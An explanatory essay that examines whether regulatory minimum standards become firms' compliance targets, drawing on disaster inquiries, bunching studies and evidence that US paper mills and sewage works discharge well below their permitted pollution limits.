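# Evidence that regulatory minimum standards become compliance targets

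## What the claim says and where it came from

Laws that protect people from pollution, fire, dangerous work or failing banks often set a minimum standard. A factory may discharge only so much waste, a bank must hold at least so much capital, and a fire door must hold back flames for at least so many minutes. Critics of such rules, and several official inquiries into disasters, have claimed that firms then stop asking how safe or clean they could be and ask only what the rule requires. On this view, firms put their effort into passing the inspection, and the regulator takes a pass to mean that all is well. If the claim is right, a minimum standard can hold good firms back, and an industry can still be dangerous even when every firm in it is certified.

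The claim is easy to believe, and it combines several smaller claims that could be true or false independently. Separating them requires a few terms.

### The terms

A *regulatory minimum* is the lowest level of performance that a rule allows. The rule may state it as a maximum. For example, a rule that restaurants must keep chilled food at 8 °C or below sets a maximum temperature, but it requires a minimum amount of cooling. Emission caps work the same way. A plant that may release at most 50 grams of dust an hour must clean its exhaust enough to meet that limit, but it may clean it further.

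A firm's *compliance margin* is the distance between its actual performance and the regulatory minimum. If the law requires fridges to be kept at 8 °C or below, a restaurant that runs its fridge at 5 °C has a margin of three degrees. That restaurant is *over-complying*, meaning it performs better than the rule requires, whether because its owner cares about food poisoning or because the fridge happens to run cold. A restaurant that sets its thermostat to 8 °C because that is the legal limit has made the minimum its *compliance target*.

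*Statutory guidance* is official advice on how to meet a legal requirement. A food authority might advise cooks to check the fridge twice a day, but a cook who instead fits a sensor with an alarm would satisfy the law just as well. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), prints the usual formula at the front of its booklets. In one of its offshore guides, HSE tells readers that following the guidance "is not compulsory", but that those who do follow it "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law". The word "normally" leaves open the possibility that a firm follows the advice and still breaks the law.

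*Conformity* is a finding that a product or firm meets the stated rules. For example, a hygiene certificate in a restaurant window records that an inspector found the kitchen met the rules on the day of the visit, but it does not establish that the food is safe.

An *outcome duty* is a legal duty to reach a result or reduce a risk, rather than to carry out a listed step. "Do not serve food that makes people ill" is an outcome duty; "keep the fridge at 8 °C or below" is not. British safety law relies heavily on one such duty, to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore division, explained how it works in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The firm weighs the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. It may stop only where these are so far out of proportion to the risk that nobody could reasonably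 expect the firm to bear them, and the firm must show that this is so. An outcome duty therefore has a stopping point, but the law does not state it as a single number for all firms to aim for.

### Three claims in one

Claim A is that firms' performance clusters at the legal minimum. Evidence for it has to come from measurements of many firms, such as fridge temperatures, emissions or staffing levels. Economists look for bunching, an unusually large number of readings just inside the legal limit.

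Claim B is that people put effort into passing the check. The relevant evidence is about how people spend their time and whether things look the same on an ordinary day as during an inspection. Sociologists use the term "ritual compliance" for one form of this, in which staff carry out the required procedure but lose sight of its purpose.

Claim C is that regulators, courts or the public take a pass as proof of safety. The evidence for it is in what these people outside the firm did after the pass, namely which warnings they set aside and which questions they stopped asking.

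Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose every restaurant in one town honestly keeps its fridge at exactly 8 °C all year, and the inspectors know that 8 is a compromise and keep watching for outbreaks. Only claim A is true there. In a second town, fridges run at anything from 3 to 12 °C, and managers spend their evenings filling in temperature logs that the inspector doesn't believe. Only B is true there. In a third town, the fridges are cold and the cooks are honest, but parents of allergic children trust the certificate in the window even though the hygiene rules don't cover allergens. The risk of a death may be highest in this town, although only C is true there.

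Evidence for one of these claims therefore gives little support to the other two. A graph of emissions clustered just under a cap supports A, but it cannot show that anyone gamed the measurement or that a regulator was fooled.

### Worse than what?

Someone who says that a minimum standard does harm is comparing it with either no rule or a better rule. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a standard because they are making different comparisons.

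An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Five plants of equal size release dust, each over its own neighbourhood, and the government introduces a cap of 50 grams an hour. The dirtiest plant has to clean up. The cleaner plants used to worry about complaints from neighbours, but now they can reply that they are within the legal limit, and they change their filters less often. The last column shows a better rule, which combines the same cap with a reason for the clean plants to stay clean, such as a charge on every gram.

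| Dust released (grams an hour) | No rule | Cap of 50 | Cap of 50 plus a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Plant 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plant 3 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Plant 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Plant 5 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 45 | 32 |
| Worst plant | 90 | 50 | 50 |

Compared with no rule, the cap raised average dust from 40 to 45 grams and cut the worst plant's dust from 90 to 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on how dust harms people. If harm is proportional to dust, the cap made the five neighbourhoods worse off overall. If harm grows faster than the dose, say with its square, the cap reduced total harm despite the higher average, because the sum of the squares fell from 12,000 to 10,225. The better rule beats the cap in both cases, because under the cap the worst plant is no cleaner and the average is 13 grams higher.

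Someone who saw the plants only after the cap came in would find all five between 40 and 50, as claim A predicts. They could not tell from those readings alone that Plant 1 had come down to the cap and Plant 5 had drifted up towards it, which is what the dispute over the cap is about.

### Where the idea comes from

The claim owes much of its authority to official inquiries, chiefly one into British workplace law, one into a nuclear accident and one into an oil-platform fire. Their conclusions were the judgements of well-informed people who had heard a great deal of evidence. But no inquiry counted how many firms only just met a minimum standard, or compared an accident site with similar sites that worked under the same rules and had no accident.

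The British inquiry came first. Reported factory accidents had been rising since 1959, and in 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry. It reported in 1972. *Reflections on Robens*, from History of Occupational Safety and Health, quotes the committee's view that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type". There were nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations, and the committee thought much of the detail was irrelevant to the real problems. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

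The Robens committee attributed accidents to apathy. It thought detailed law encouraged apathy by teaching managers and workers to leave safety to the state instead of taking responsibility themselves. This theory of motive is close to claim A, since a manager who thinks safety is the inspector's job has no reason to do more than the inspector requires. But apathy would also explain why some firms never reach the minimum, and the committee didn't distinguish them in its argument from firms that stop at the minimum.

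Parliament turned the report into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which placed broad duties on employers. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1973), one member complained that anyone with a fortnight's experience in a steelworks could have told the committee as much in ten minutes. Health and Safety Matters' *Lesson in safety* (2022) recalls later, harsher criticism from the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who called the committee's picture of rules "distorted", and the author Patrick Kinnersly, who called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would vanish if everybody pulled together. The same article credits the report with helping to cut deaths at work from over 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to about a tenth of that. Deaths did fall, but mines, foundries and shipyards closed in the same decades, so the fall doesn't show whether Robens was right about rules.

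In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report that autumn contains the plainest early statement of the claim. In the chapter *Attitudes and Practices*, the commissioners wrote that regulations as bulky and complex as those then in force could themselves be bad for nuclear safety. They said that utilities, suppliers and the regulator all had to spend "immense efforts" on making sure that plants complied (claim B). They also wrote, "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety" (claim C). In their chapter on the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the federal regulator, they added that so vast a body of rules tends to narrow the industry's attention.

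The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had at least one concrete case. Time's *Energy* reported that the utility's training for control-room operators met the regulator's standards, but that the commissioners judged those standards "shallow" and said they had not prepared operators for the accident. The case is a good example of conformity without safety, but it shows only that the standard was poor, not that the utility would have trained its operators better without one. The commission still recommended a new regulatory agency to prescribe strict standards. It added that the industry must also set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting a regulation "does not guarantee safety".

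The third disaster was Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that exploded and burned in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent 13 months on the inquiry and reported in November 1990. According to Vielvoye (1990), who covered the report for the Oil & Gas Journal, it criticized many of the existing rules for imposing solutions where they should have set objectives, and said the guidance notes could be read in ways that discouraged alternatives. Cullen saw a danger that compliance would take precedence over wider safety considerations. That is a weaker claim than saying this had happened on Piper Alpha.

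Cullen instead found that the operator, Occidental, had safety procedures on paper but did not carry them out properly. Workers restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance, although a system of written permits existed to prevent this. Managers had heard of no problems with the permits, so they assumed the system worked. Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the fire, and missed deficiencies that were easy to see. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". Piper Alpha bears far more on claim C than on claim A, because it was a badly run platform with inspections too weak to detect the problems, rather than a case of a firm settling at the legal minimum.

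Cullen's remedy was the *safety case*, a document in which the operator has to demonstrate to the regulator that it has identified its major hazards and controls them adequately. It kept minimum standards. On the day of publication, the minister told the Commons that the new regulations should mainly set goals, but that some detailed prescriptive ones would remain (Hansard 1990). Barrell, who had to put the scheme into practice, rejected the idea that everything should be negotiable case by case. He reported that Cullen had wanted the standards for accepting a safety case to be tough, because they would be a main source of pressure for improvement. Here a minimum is supposed to make firms improve, so Cullen was comparing the old rules with better ones, not with having no rules.

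Of the three inquiries, at least the two British ones were not independent of each other. The same minister said in a debate the following March that Cullen's conclusions drew on and confirmed those of Robens (Hansard, 1991). Regulators were already familiar with the idea by then. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the US offshore regulator had rewritten its rules in April 1988, three months before Piper Alpha, partly to discourage a "compliance mentality".

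Twenty-two years later, under that same regulator, the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, described "a culture of minimal compliance with regulations" at the two companies, BP and Transocean, in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). The phrase matches claim A almost word for word. The evidence for it is that both companies had written good safety practices into their own policies but had not applied them at the well. No regulation at the time required them to have a safety management system, because the regulator had relied since the 1990s on operators adopting an industry code voluntarily. Macondo is therefore evidence about the first of the two comparisons, what firms do where there is no rule, and much weaker evidence about whether a rule would have lowered their practices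 to the level it required.

People who want looser rules, or none, have also found the claim useful. Offshore Engineer, a trade magazine, warned that under detailed rules an operator can keep to the letter "and then stop", and reported a survey in which 76% of respondents thought goal-setting regulation the most effective kind. They may well be right, but many of them would be the ones free to choose how to meet the goals. In 2006, after a study of 310 offshore incidents with 13 deaths, the US regulator proposed making parts of the voluntary code compulsory. According to CSB, an industry committee that included BP replied in September 2009 that the record-keeping involved did nothing to keep anyone safe. The committee was using claim B as a reason to have no rule. The regulator made safety management systems compulsory only after the blowout.

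## How to tell whether firms aim at a minimum

Researchers can test claims A, B and C in several ways. The methods need different data, and none tests all three well.

| Design | What the researcher needs | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching at the legal line | Exact readings from many firms | A, or B if firms report their own readings |
| Ratio of actual to permitted performance | Readings, and each firm's own limit | A |
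| Before and after a limit changes | Readings from both periods, for affected and unaffected firms | A |
| Independent re-measurement | A second reading outside the firm's control | B |
| Experiments | The power to assign rules or checks at random | A and B, sometimes C |
| Watching inspections, and accident inquiries | Access to sites, documents and witnesses | B and C |

### Counting the excess at the line

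Economists developed the bunching method to study income tax. When the tax rate jumps at a certain income, some people have a reason to keep their income just below that level. A legal limit on dust gives a plant a similar reason to keep its dust just under the limit.

Suzuki, in *Bunching Estimation and Its Theoretical and Empirical Progress*, sets out the steps. The researcher sorts the readings into bins of equal width and counts each bin. They set aside a window around the legal line, where the rule may have moved people, and fit a smooth curve (usually a polynomial) to the counts outside it. Then they extend the curve across the window to estimate how many readings each bin would have held without the rule. The excess mass is the sum of the gaps between the real counts and the curve, over the bins just inside the line:

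B = Σ (nⱼ − cⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of readings in bin j and cⱼ is the height of the curve in that bin. To compare settings of different sizes, researchers often divide B by the average height of the curve in those bins and call the result b.

In this invented example, 1,000 plants may each emit at most 50 grams of dust an hour. Some of the dirtier plants would rather pay a fine than clean up. The window runs from 40 to 70 grams, and the curve is a straight line to keep the arithmetic easy.

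| Dust (grams an hour) | Plants counted | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| 10–20 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| 20–30 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| 30–40 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 40–50 | 225 | 105 | +120 |
| 50–60 | 25 | 95 | −70 |
| 60–70 | 35 | 85 | −50 |
| 70–80 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 80–90 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 90–100 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The excess mass is 225 − 105 = 120 plants, and b is 120 ÷ 105, or about 1.1. Just over half the plants in the last legal bin are there because of the cap. The two bins above the cap are missing 120 plants, which suggests that the extra plants were over the cap and cleaned up until they met it.

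Suppose instead that 120 clean plants, 30 from each of the four cleanest bins, had stopped maintaining their filters. The last legal bin would still hold 225 plants, but the shortfall would be in the cleanest bins, and the bins above the cap would be as full as before. This is the harm that critics of minimum standards have in mind, and the bunching method is poorly suited to finding it. The researcher fits the curve to the bins outside the window, assuming the rule did not affect them. If clean plants have become dirtier, those bins already hold too few plants, so the fitted curve hides part of the change. Bunching is therefore good evidence that firms respond to a limit, but weak evidence that the limit made good firms worse.

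Even where that assumption holds, the size of the excess depends on the curve. Suzuki reports a proof by other economists that researchers cannot infer how strongly people respond from one distribution, observed under one set of tax rates, without assuming something about its shape. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tested how much this matters for public buyers in Colombia, who may use a quick procedure for purchases up to a legal value and must use a more demanding one above it. Below the limit for small purchases, they found 49,631 more purchases than the curve predicted, or 86% of the purchases in the last five percent below the limit. They then repeated the estimate with 80 combinations of curve and window. The excess count, B, stayed between 42,447 and 58,917, but b ranged from 14.4 to 54.3, so b alone is not a reliable measure.

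The Colombian study also tested whether the spike at the legal line came from a preference for round numbers, since legal lines often fall on them. In Colombia the line depends on the agency's budget and moves every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the spike moved with it, which a preference for round numbers would not explain. When they placed the line where it had been a year earlier, the excess disappeared. Large consulting contracts go through the same procedure whatever their value, and they showed no excess at the higher of the two legal lines. Some other purchases showed a small spike at the line even though it did not apply to them. From this, the two researchers estimated that roughly a tenth of the main result comes from people using the line as a convenient number.

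Equipment that comes in fixed sizes can also make plants cluster just below a cap. If the standard filter on the market happens to let through 48 grams, hundreds of plants will emit 48 grams whether or not the cap is 50. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) covers such clusters in general terms, as a fixed background mass that looks the same as a real response. With such a mass in the data, the statistical noise no longer shrinks along with the incentive, so a weak response is hard to detect. A researcher can check whether plants in a country without the cap also emit 48 grams. But the filter maker may have designed the 48-gram model for the 50-gram cap, in which case the cap does explain the cluster. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, by Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, found a similar response in Danish tax records, with employers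 tailoring the jobs they offer to the tax incentives their workers face.

Firms may be aiming at a limit even when the data show no spike there. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked at American tax returns from 1979 to 1994 and found clear bunching only at the income where tax starts. The 2010 journal version reported the same. He noted that people who can't control their income exactly will form a low hump around a threshold instead of a spike. After a reform moved the threshold, he found far more bunching in 1994 than in 1988, so people had needed years to adjust. Furnace dust is probably harder to control than a salary. A study may miss firms that are aiming at a limit if it is run soon after the limit takes effect, or if noisy instruments spread the readings to both sides of it.

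A spike in numbers that firms or officials report themselves may also come from how they report them. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the air-pollution figures that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010, when a day counted as a "blue-sky day" only if pollution stayed within a cut-off. In about half the cities, the distribution of reported coarse-dust levels broke sharply at the cut-off. Weather and traffic are unlikely to cause such a break, so officials most likely adjusted the figures. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, later estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated. These spikes support claim B, that effort goes into the check, but are weak evidence of how clean the air was.

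When firms produce both a product and its rating, it can be hard to tell whether a better rating reflects a better product. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers made fine adjustments to their fuel-economy ratings so that a model just qualified for better treatment. A carmaker can improve a rating by making the car burn less fuel on the road or by tuning it for the test, and in both cases ratings cluster just above the cutoff.

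### How far below the limit?

Where every plant has its own limit, a researcher can divide what each plant releases by what its permit allows. A plant that releases 35 grams under a permit for 50 has a ratio of 0.7. This calculation needs no fitted curve and puts large and small plants on one scale. Economists have used it on American paper mills, which often discharge far less than their permits allow. Ratios near 1 across a group of firms fit claim A, while ratios near 0.5 seem to contradict it.

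The second inference can be wrong because a plant's dust emissions vary from day to day. Suppose two managers care only about the cap of 50 grams, and each accepts a breach on one day in a hundred. If emissions follow a normal distribution, each must keep the average 2.33 standard deviations below the cap. If the first plant's standard deviation is 2 grams, its manager aims for an average of about 45 grams, a ratio of 0.91. If the second plant's is 8 grams, its manager has to aim for about 31 grams, a ratio of 0.63. The second plant averages far less than the cap allows, but only because its manager wants to avoid fines. One check is to compare steady plants with erratic ones. If firms keep these margins only to avoid fines, the steady plants should run close to their limits.

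Ratios near 1 can also mislead. If a regulator bases each plant's permit limit on what the plant already achieves, every plant starts with a ratio close to 1 without having aimed at the limit. The same problem can affect a bunching study when a regulator sets a national limit at a level most of the industry had already reached.

### When the limit moves

The best way to address that problem is to use readings from before the rule. The researcher measures the change among firms the new limit covers and subtracts the change over the same period among similar firms it does not cover. This removes the effects of whatever influenced both groups, such as cheaper filters or a recession.

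The best evidence comes from firms that already met the new limit. Suppose one region lowers its cap on dust emissions from 50 grams to 40 and a neighbouring region doesn't. Among plants already below 40, the average falls from 31 to 26 in the first region and from 31 to 29 in the second. The estimated effect of the lower cap is (26 − 31) − (29 − 31) = −3 grams. The law did not require these plants to cut their dust, so the extra 3-gram reduction suggests they had been aiming for a margin below the cap. A plant that was clean for other reasons, such as local complaints, would have had no reason to respond to the lower cap.

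With readings from before a region's first cap, researchers could also use the same calculation to detect the drift that a test for bunching misses. If there were drift, clean plants would become dirtier after the cap took effect, while similar plants elsewhere would not. These early readings are often missing because regulators tend to start measuring when they start regulating.

Comparing firms before and after a limit takes effect can mislead. Firms may prepare years ahead, so the "before" readings already include part of the response. The dirtiest plants may close, which lowers the average even though no plant has changed. A regulator may also tighten a limit just when the technology becomes cheap, and then firms in that industry would have improved anyway. Evidence from after a repeal can mislead too. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching in Chile at a procurement line that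 a 2024 reform had abolished, but Suzuki notes that in tax data bunching can outlast the threshold. Someone who checks soon after a repeal could therefore wrongly conclude that the rule had never caused the bunching.

### Measuring again

When firms or their paid auditors supply the numbers, a researcher can send someone else to measure the same thing. In an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, a second team took new readings at factories the auditors had already tested. The gap between the two readings measures how far the official result was from the truth, which bears closely on claim B. If the regulator had accepted the official results without checking them, the gap also bears on claim C.

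Instruments are noisy, so two honest readings of one chimney will differ, but the second should be higher about as often as it is lower. If the second reading is nearly always higher, and the first ones crowd together just under the limit, noise is a poor explanation. The researcher must choose the plants at random, though. If they revisit only plants with suspiciously good results, some of those results will have been good by luck, and the second readings will tend to be worse even if nobody cheated. Timing matters too, because a factory running at half load on the day of the audit and at full load a week later can give two correct readings that are far apart.

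### Experiments

In a laboratory experiment, volunteers can play the part of firms and decide how much of their own money to spend on preventing harm to other players. The researcher randomly chooses which groups face a legal minimum. If generous players spend less when there is a minimum, the rule has pulled them down towards it. Because some groups have no minimum, the researcher can directly compare behaviour with and without one, which emission data often don't allow. Experiments can also test claim C, for example by showing people a certificate and asking how safe they think the product is.

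A volunteer in a laboratory experiment, who chooses alone for an hour and for small sums, is not much like a company with engineers, insurers and a reputation. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence that people can react to a minimum in a certain way than they are of how much firms do so.

Field experiments use real firms, but they usually vary only how compliance is checked, for instance how often an inspector visits or who pays the auditor. Few legislatures would let a researcher randomly exempt firms from a safety law. Field experiments therefore give stronger evidence on claim B than on claim A. People also behave differently when they know researchers are measuring them, which can make a new form of inspection look more effective than it will be once it is routine.

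### Watching inspections, and the trouble with inquiries

Data sets don't record what a manager does in the week before an inspection or which question an inspector decides not to ask. To find out, researchers have gone along on visits, as sociologists did for years in nursing homes, and compared what staff do on inspection days and ordinary days. This lets them see ritual compliance as it happens, but their presence may change what people do, and the sites that let them in may be the better-run ones. Researchers also can't tell from a handful of sites how often something happens across an industry, unless they chose the sites at random.

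An accident inquiry has better access because it can often compel witnesses and demand internal documents. There may be no better source for claim C, since an inquiry can establish which warnings a regulator received and why the regulator set them aside. However, an inquiry takes place because something went wrong, so it is a poor guide to how common a failing is.

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 sites, 100 do only the minimum and 900 do more. If 10% of the minimum sites have a disaster and 1% of the others do, there are 10 disasters in the first group and 9 in the second. More than half of the inquiries would then find a firm that had done only the minimum, and a reader of their reports could easily conclude that most of the industry did the same, although 90% of sites did more.

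The same reports can't establish that doing only the minimum caused the disasters. If 950 of 1,000 sites did only the minimum and this made no difference to the risk, about 95% of disasters would still happen at those sites. To tell whether it made a difference, an investigator needs to know how many sites without accidents also did only the minimum. A single disaster is even weaker evidence, because a firm that stopped at the minimum could be found in an industry where almost every firm does so or in one where hardly any do. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight, which can make a gap in the rules look obvious after a fire even if it looked trivial to an inspector beforehand.

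## Why many polluters stay far below their permits

Economists who compared American paper mills' monthly discharges with their permit limits found that the mills discharge far less waste than they are allowed to. If the mills treated the limits as their goal, they would discharge about as much as their permits allow. This is the strongest evidence against claim A, and it comes from the industry that releases more conventional water pollution than any other in the United States.

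Under the Clean Water Act, each mill needs a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The two that get the most attention are biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) and suspended solids. BOD is the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down the waste, which can leave too little for fish. Suspended solids are fibres and other particles in the water. Mills measure both and report monthly figures to the state regulator.

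Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, collected these reports for 251 large mills in 28 states. The data cover 1990 to 2004 except 1997, which the public database no longer held. They divided each mill's discharge by its permitted amount, and if a mill had several outlets, they used the one with the highest ratio.

| Discharge as a share of the permitted amount | BOD | Suspended solids |
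|---|---|---|
| Average | 38% | 31% |
| 25th percentile (cleaner mills) | 17% | 13% |
| Median | 33% | 25% |
| 90th percentile (dirtier mills) | 75% | 62% |

In an average month about 1% of the mills were in violation, but 123 mills exceeded a limit at least once over the 14 years. About half of the BOD violations came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed.

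### Why a clean mill reacts to another mill's fine

Shimshack and Ward used a regression to estimate how a state's fine against one mill affected discharges at the other mills in that state over the next 12 months. The regression compared each mill's ratio of actual to permitted discharges with its own usual level, allowing for the season, nationwide changes from year to year and a steady trend at each mill. The ratio fell by about 0.024 for both pollutants, a cut of roughly 6% in BOD and 8% in solids.

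An average can fall because a few mills in breach clean up, so the study also used quantile regressions, which estimate the change at chosen points of the distribution. For BOD, the ratio fell by 0.026 (about 16%) at the 25th percentile and by 0.041 (about 5%) at the 90th, so the proportional drop was larger at the cleaner end. Even the 90th percentile is well inside the limit, so most of the improvement came from mills that already complied.

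The result held up under some checks. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the fines at random among the mills, the effect nearly disappeared. In a simple before-and-after comparison that excluded the fined mill, BOD fell 5% and solids fell 10% from the year before a fine to the year after. But there were only 39 fines, in 13 states, and mills in those states had two to four times as many violations as mills elsewhere, so the estimate may not hold for states where regulators never fine mills.

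A fine on one mill is news for the others, because it shows that the regulator is willing to punish. The news matters to a clean mill because no mill controls its discharge exactly. Most treat their waste with microorganisms, often in open basins, and the process is sensitive to temperature, acidity and light. A mill therefore chooses an average, and chance does the rest. Its expected cost is

A(z) + p × F × P(z + swing > L)

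Here z is the average discharge the mill aims for, L is its limit, A(z) is the cost of cleaning the waste down to z, p is the chance that the regulator punishes a breach, and F is the penalty. The last term is the probability that a random swing carries the discharge over the limit. A lower target raises the cleaning cost but makes a breach less likely, so the mill cleans until removing another unit would cost more than the expected penalty it would avoid.

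Suppose a manager, like those of the two dust plants earlier, accepts a 1% chance of a breach and so aims 2.33 standard deviations below the limit. After a neighbouring mill pays a fine, the manager accepts only a 0.5% chance and aims 2.58 standard deviations below it.

| Standard deviation of the swings | Average discharge at a 1% risk | Average discharge at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
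| 10 | 77 | 74 |
| 30 | 30 | 23 |

A mill whose discharges don't vary stays at 100% of its allowance regardless of the fines its neighbours pay. The mill with the most variable discharges makes the largest cut, even though it was already discharging only 30% of its allowance.

Holding the risk at 1% for every mill is a simplification. A manager who weighs the cost of cleaning against the cost of a breach will accept more risk where cleaning reduces it less. Suppose each further unit below 100 costs $100 a month to remove, and a breach costs the mill $37,500 on average. The mill with a standard deviation of 10 still aims for an average of 77 and a 1% risk. The mill with a standard deviation of 30 aims for about 46 and breaches its limit in 3% to 4% of months, because each unit of cleaning lowers its risk much less.

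Shimshack and Ward tested this account by estimating each mill's risk of an accidental breach from how much its discharges had varied in the past. After a fine, mills with a higher BOD risk cut BOD more than those with a lower risk, as the model predicts. The study found no such pattern for solids. Mills instead cut solids more when their BOD risk was high, probably because the same treatment removes both. Some over-compliance, then, is a side effect of efforts to meet a different limit.

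How strongly plants respond also depends on the regulator's record. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that a fine cuts the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Shimshack and Ward (2018) later found that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at plants that seldom offend. These plants are no more sensitive to the threat than others, but regulators rarely have to carry it out against them, so the threat takes little enforcement to maintain. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of manufacturing plants between 1995 and 2001, found that where enforcement was weak, making punishment a little more likely or more severe could backfire.

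### How much of the margin is insurance

If a mill keeps a compliance margin only to avoid fines when its pollution swings randomly, a defender of claim A could fairly say that the minimum is still its target. To answer this, a researcher has to find out how much of the margin would remain without those swings.

In the Environmental Law Institute's workshop proceedings *Beyond Compliance* (2001), Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz report that BOD concentrations at about 2,500 plants, nearly nine in ten of them sewage works, averaged 40% of the permitted level from 1992 to 1999. If plants keep this margin as insurance against exceeding their limits, those with more variable discharges should aim lower. This was true among 952 sewage works with a limit of 30 milligrams a litre. The relationship was weaker where the limit was 45 milligrams and absent where it was 20, and the economists could not explain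 the difference.

Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimated how much plants would discharge if their discharges did not fluctuate. He excluded plants whose discharges had changed abruptly, for example after installing new equipment, which left 764. He predicted that these plants would still discharge only about 60% of the permitted amount. They actually discharged around 40%, which suggests that a safety margin against fluctuations accounts for perhaps a third of the gap below the limit. Horowitz attributed most of the rest to pressure from the surrounding community. He also suggested that some managers may not realise how far below the limit they are, because the readings vary so much. Bandyopadhyay's *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, the journal version of the work,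 keeps the main conclusion that plants over-comply even after allowing for the safety margin.

The 60% figure is an average predicted by a statistical model for conditions under which nobody has observed these plants. Horowitz reported that 10% to 25% of the plants in his sample were not over-complying, and that some were seriously in breach. Small plants in poorer communities were more likely to break their limits. In the workshop paper, a first look at other pollutants did not show the same widespread over-compliance, though the data were too scarce for a proper analysis.

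Plants stay below their permits partly to guard against swings in their discharges, and the size of this safety margin depends on how the law is written. Horowitz pointed out that if plants could trade permits freely, they could buy extra allowance in bad months and sell the surplus in good ones. They could then discharge exactly their permitted amounts on average without risking a violation, and total pollution would rise substantially. Checking annual averages instead of monthly ones would have a similar effect, because the swings partly cancel out over a year. Daily limits would push discharges down. Relaxing the checks can therefore shrink the margin even if the limits stay the same.

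How far plants stay below their limits seems to depend partly on whether anyone is monitoring the river. Chakraborti, in *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, studied 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia between 1990 and 2010, while monitoring of the surrounding water fell by 70%. Compared with a control group, the affected plants raised their BOD discharges by 18% to 39%. A plant that had been at 40% of its limit would still be at no more than 56% after such a rise, so its permit would not have prevented the increase. This is among the more recent evidence on over-compliance, and it suggests that the margin is less secure than the mill data alone would indicate.

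### Were the permits simply lax?

Many polluters may stay far below their permits because the limits were too easy to meet. If a permit allows 100 tons and a mill would release 40 tons without any law, releasing 40% of its limit doesn't show that the mill made an effort to cut pollution.

In 1992, the pulp and paper industry released only half of the BOD that its permits allowed. If the permits had required no effort, removing the last ton would have cost nothing, but *The Costs of Water Pollution Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (McClelland and Horowitz 1999) estimated that it cost about $13,000. The response to fines also suggests that the permits required effort, since a mill that would never come near its limit has no reason to spend money when the state fines another mill.

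Another version of the reply is that mills could not buy cleaning equipment in small increments. A mill may have had to choose between a system that fell just short of its permit and one that met it with room to spare, and once it had bought the better system, running it would cost little extra. The $13,000 estimate counts against this too. Most of the plant histories in the workshop paper also count against it, because they show discharges falling gradually rather than all at once. However, Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz called the overall evidence on abatement costs meagre, and the $13,000 estimate covers one industry in one year.

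The cost estimate also implies that the fines alone cannot explain much cleaning. Shimshack and Ward's figures imply roughly 590 monthly violations and 39 fines averaging $32,700. That is about one fine for every 15 violations, or some $2,200 per violation, enough to remove a sixth of a ton of BOD. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine also signals heavier sanctions to come, and that regulators rarely need to impose severe ones if firms believe the threat. That is plausible, but they could not observe what managers believed. They also did not try to explain why the average mill's discharges stay so low year after year, only why they fall further after a fine.

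So mills had to make an effort to meet their permits. The permits may still have allowed too much pollution, because a mill discharging 40% of a generous limit can do more harm than one discharging 95% of a strict limit. McConnell and Chakraborti (2012), in *Does Ambient Water Quality Affect the Stringency of Regulations?*, found that regulators adjusted BOD limits to local water quality. A limit therefore partly reflects regulators' judgement about the river, and the ratio of discharge to limit does not show whether that judgement was right.

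### Could the readings be false?

All these figures come from the plants' own reports. As the Chinese air-pollution data showed, people who report their own readings sometimes adjust them. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz listed falsification among the possible explanations for over-compliance and conceded that they could not settle the matter with their data.

Shimshack and Ward had slightly more evidence that the mills' reports were accurate. An employee who falsifies a report can go to prison, whereas the mill pays the fine for an honest report of a breach. A 1999 EPA review had also confirmed that the database was accurate. Finally, they found no significant difference between the discharges mills reported when an inspector came to take samples and those they reported at other times. This last test is fairly weak, since a mill that cleans up for the visit and lies the rest of the year could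 report the same figure throughout.

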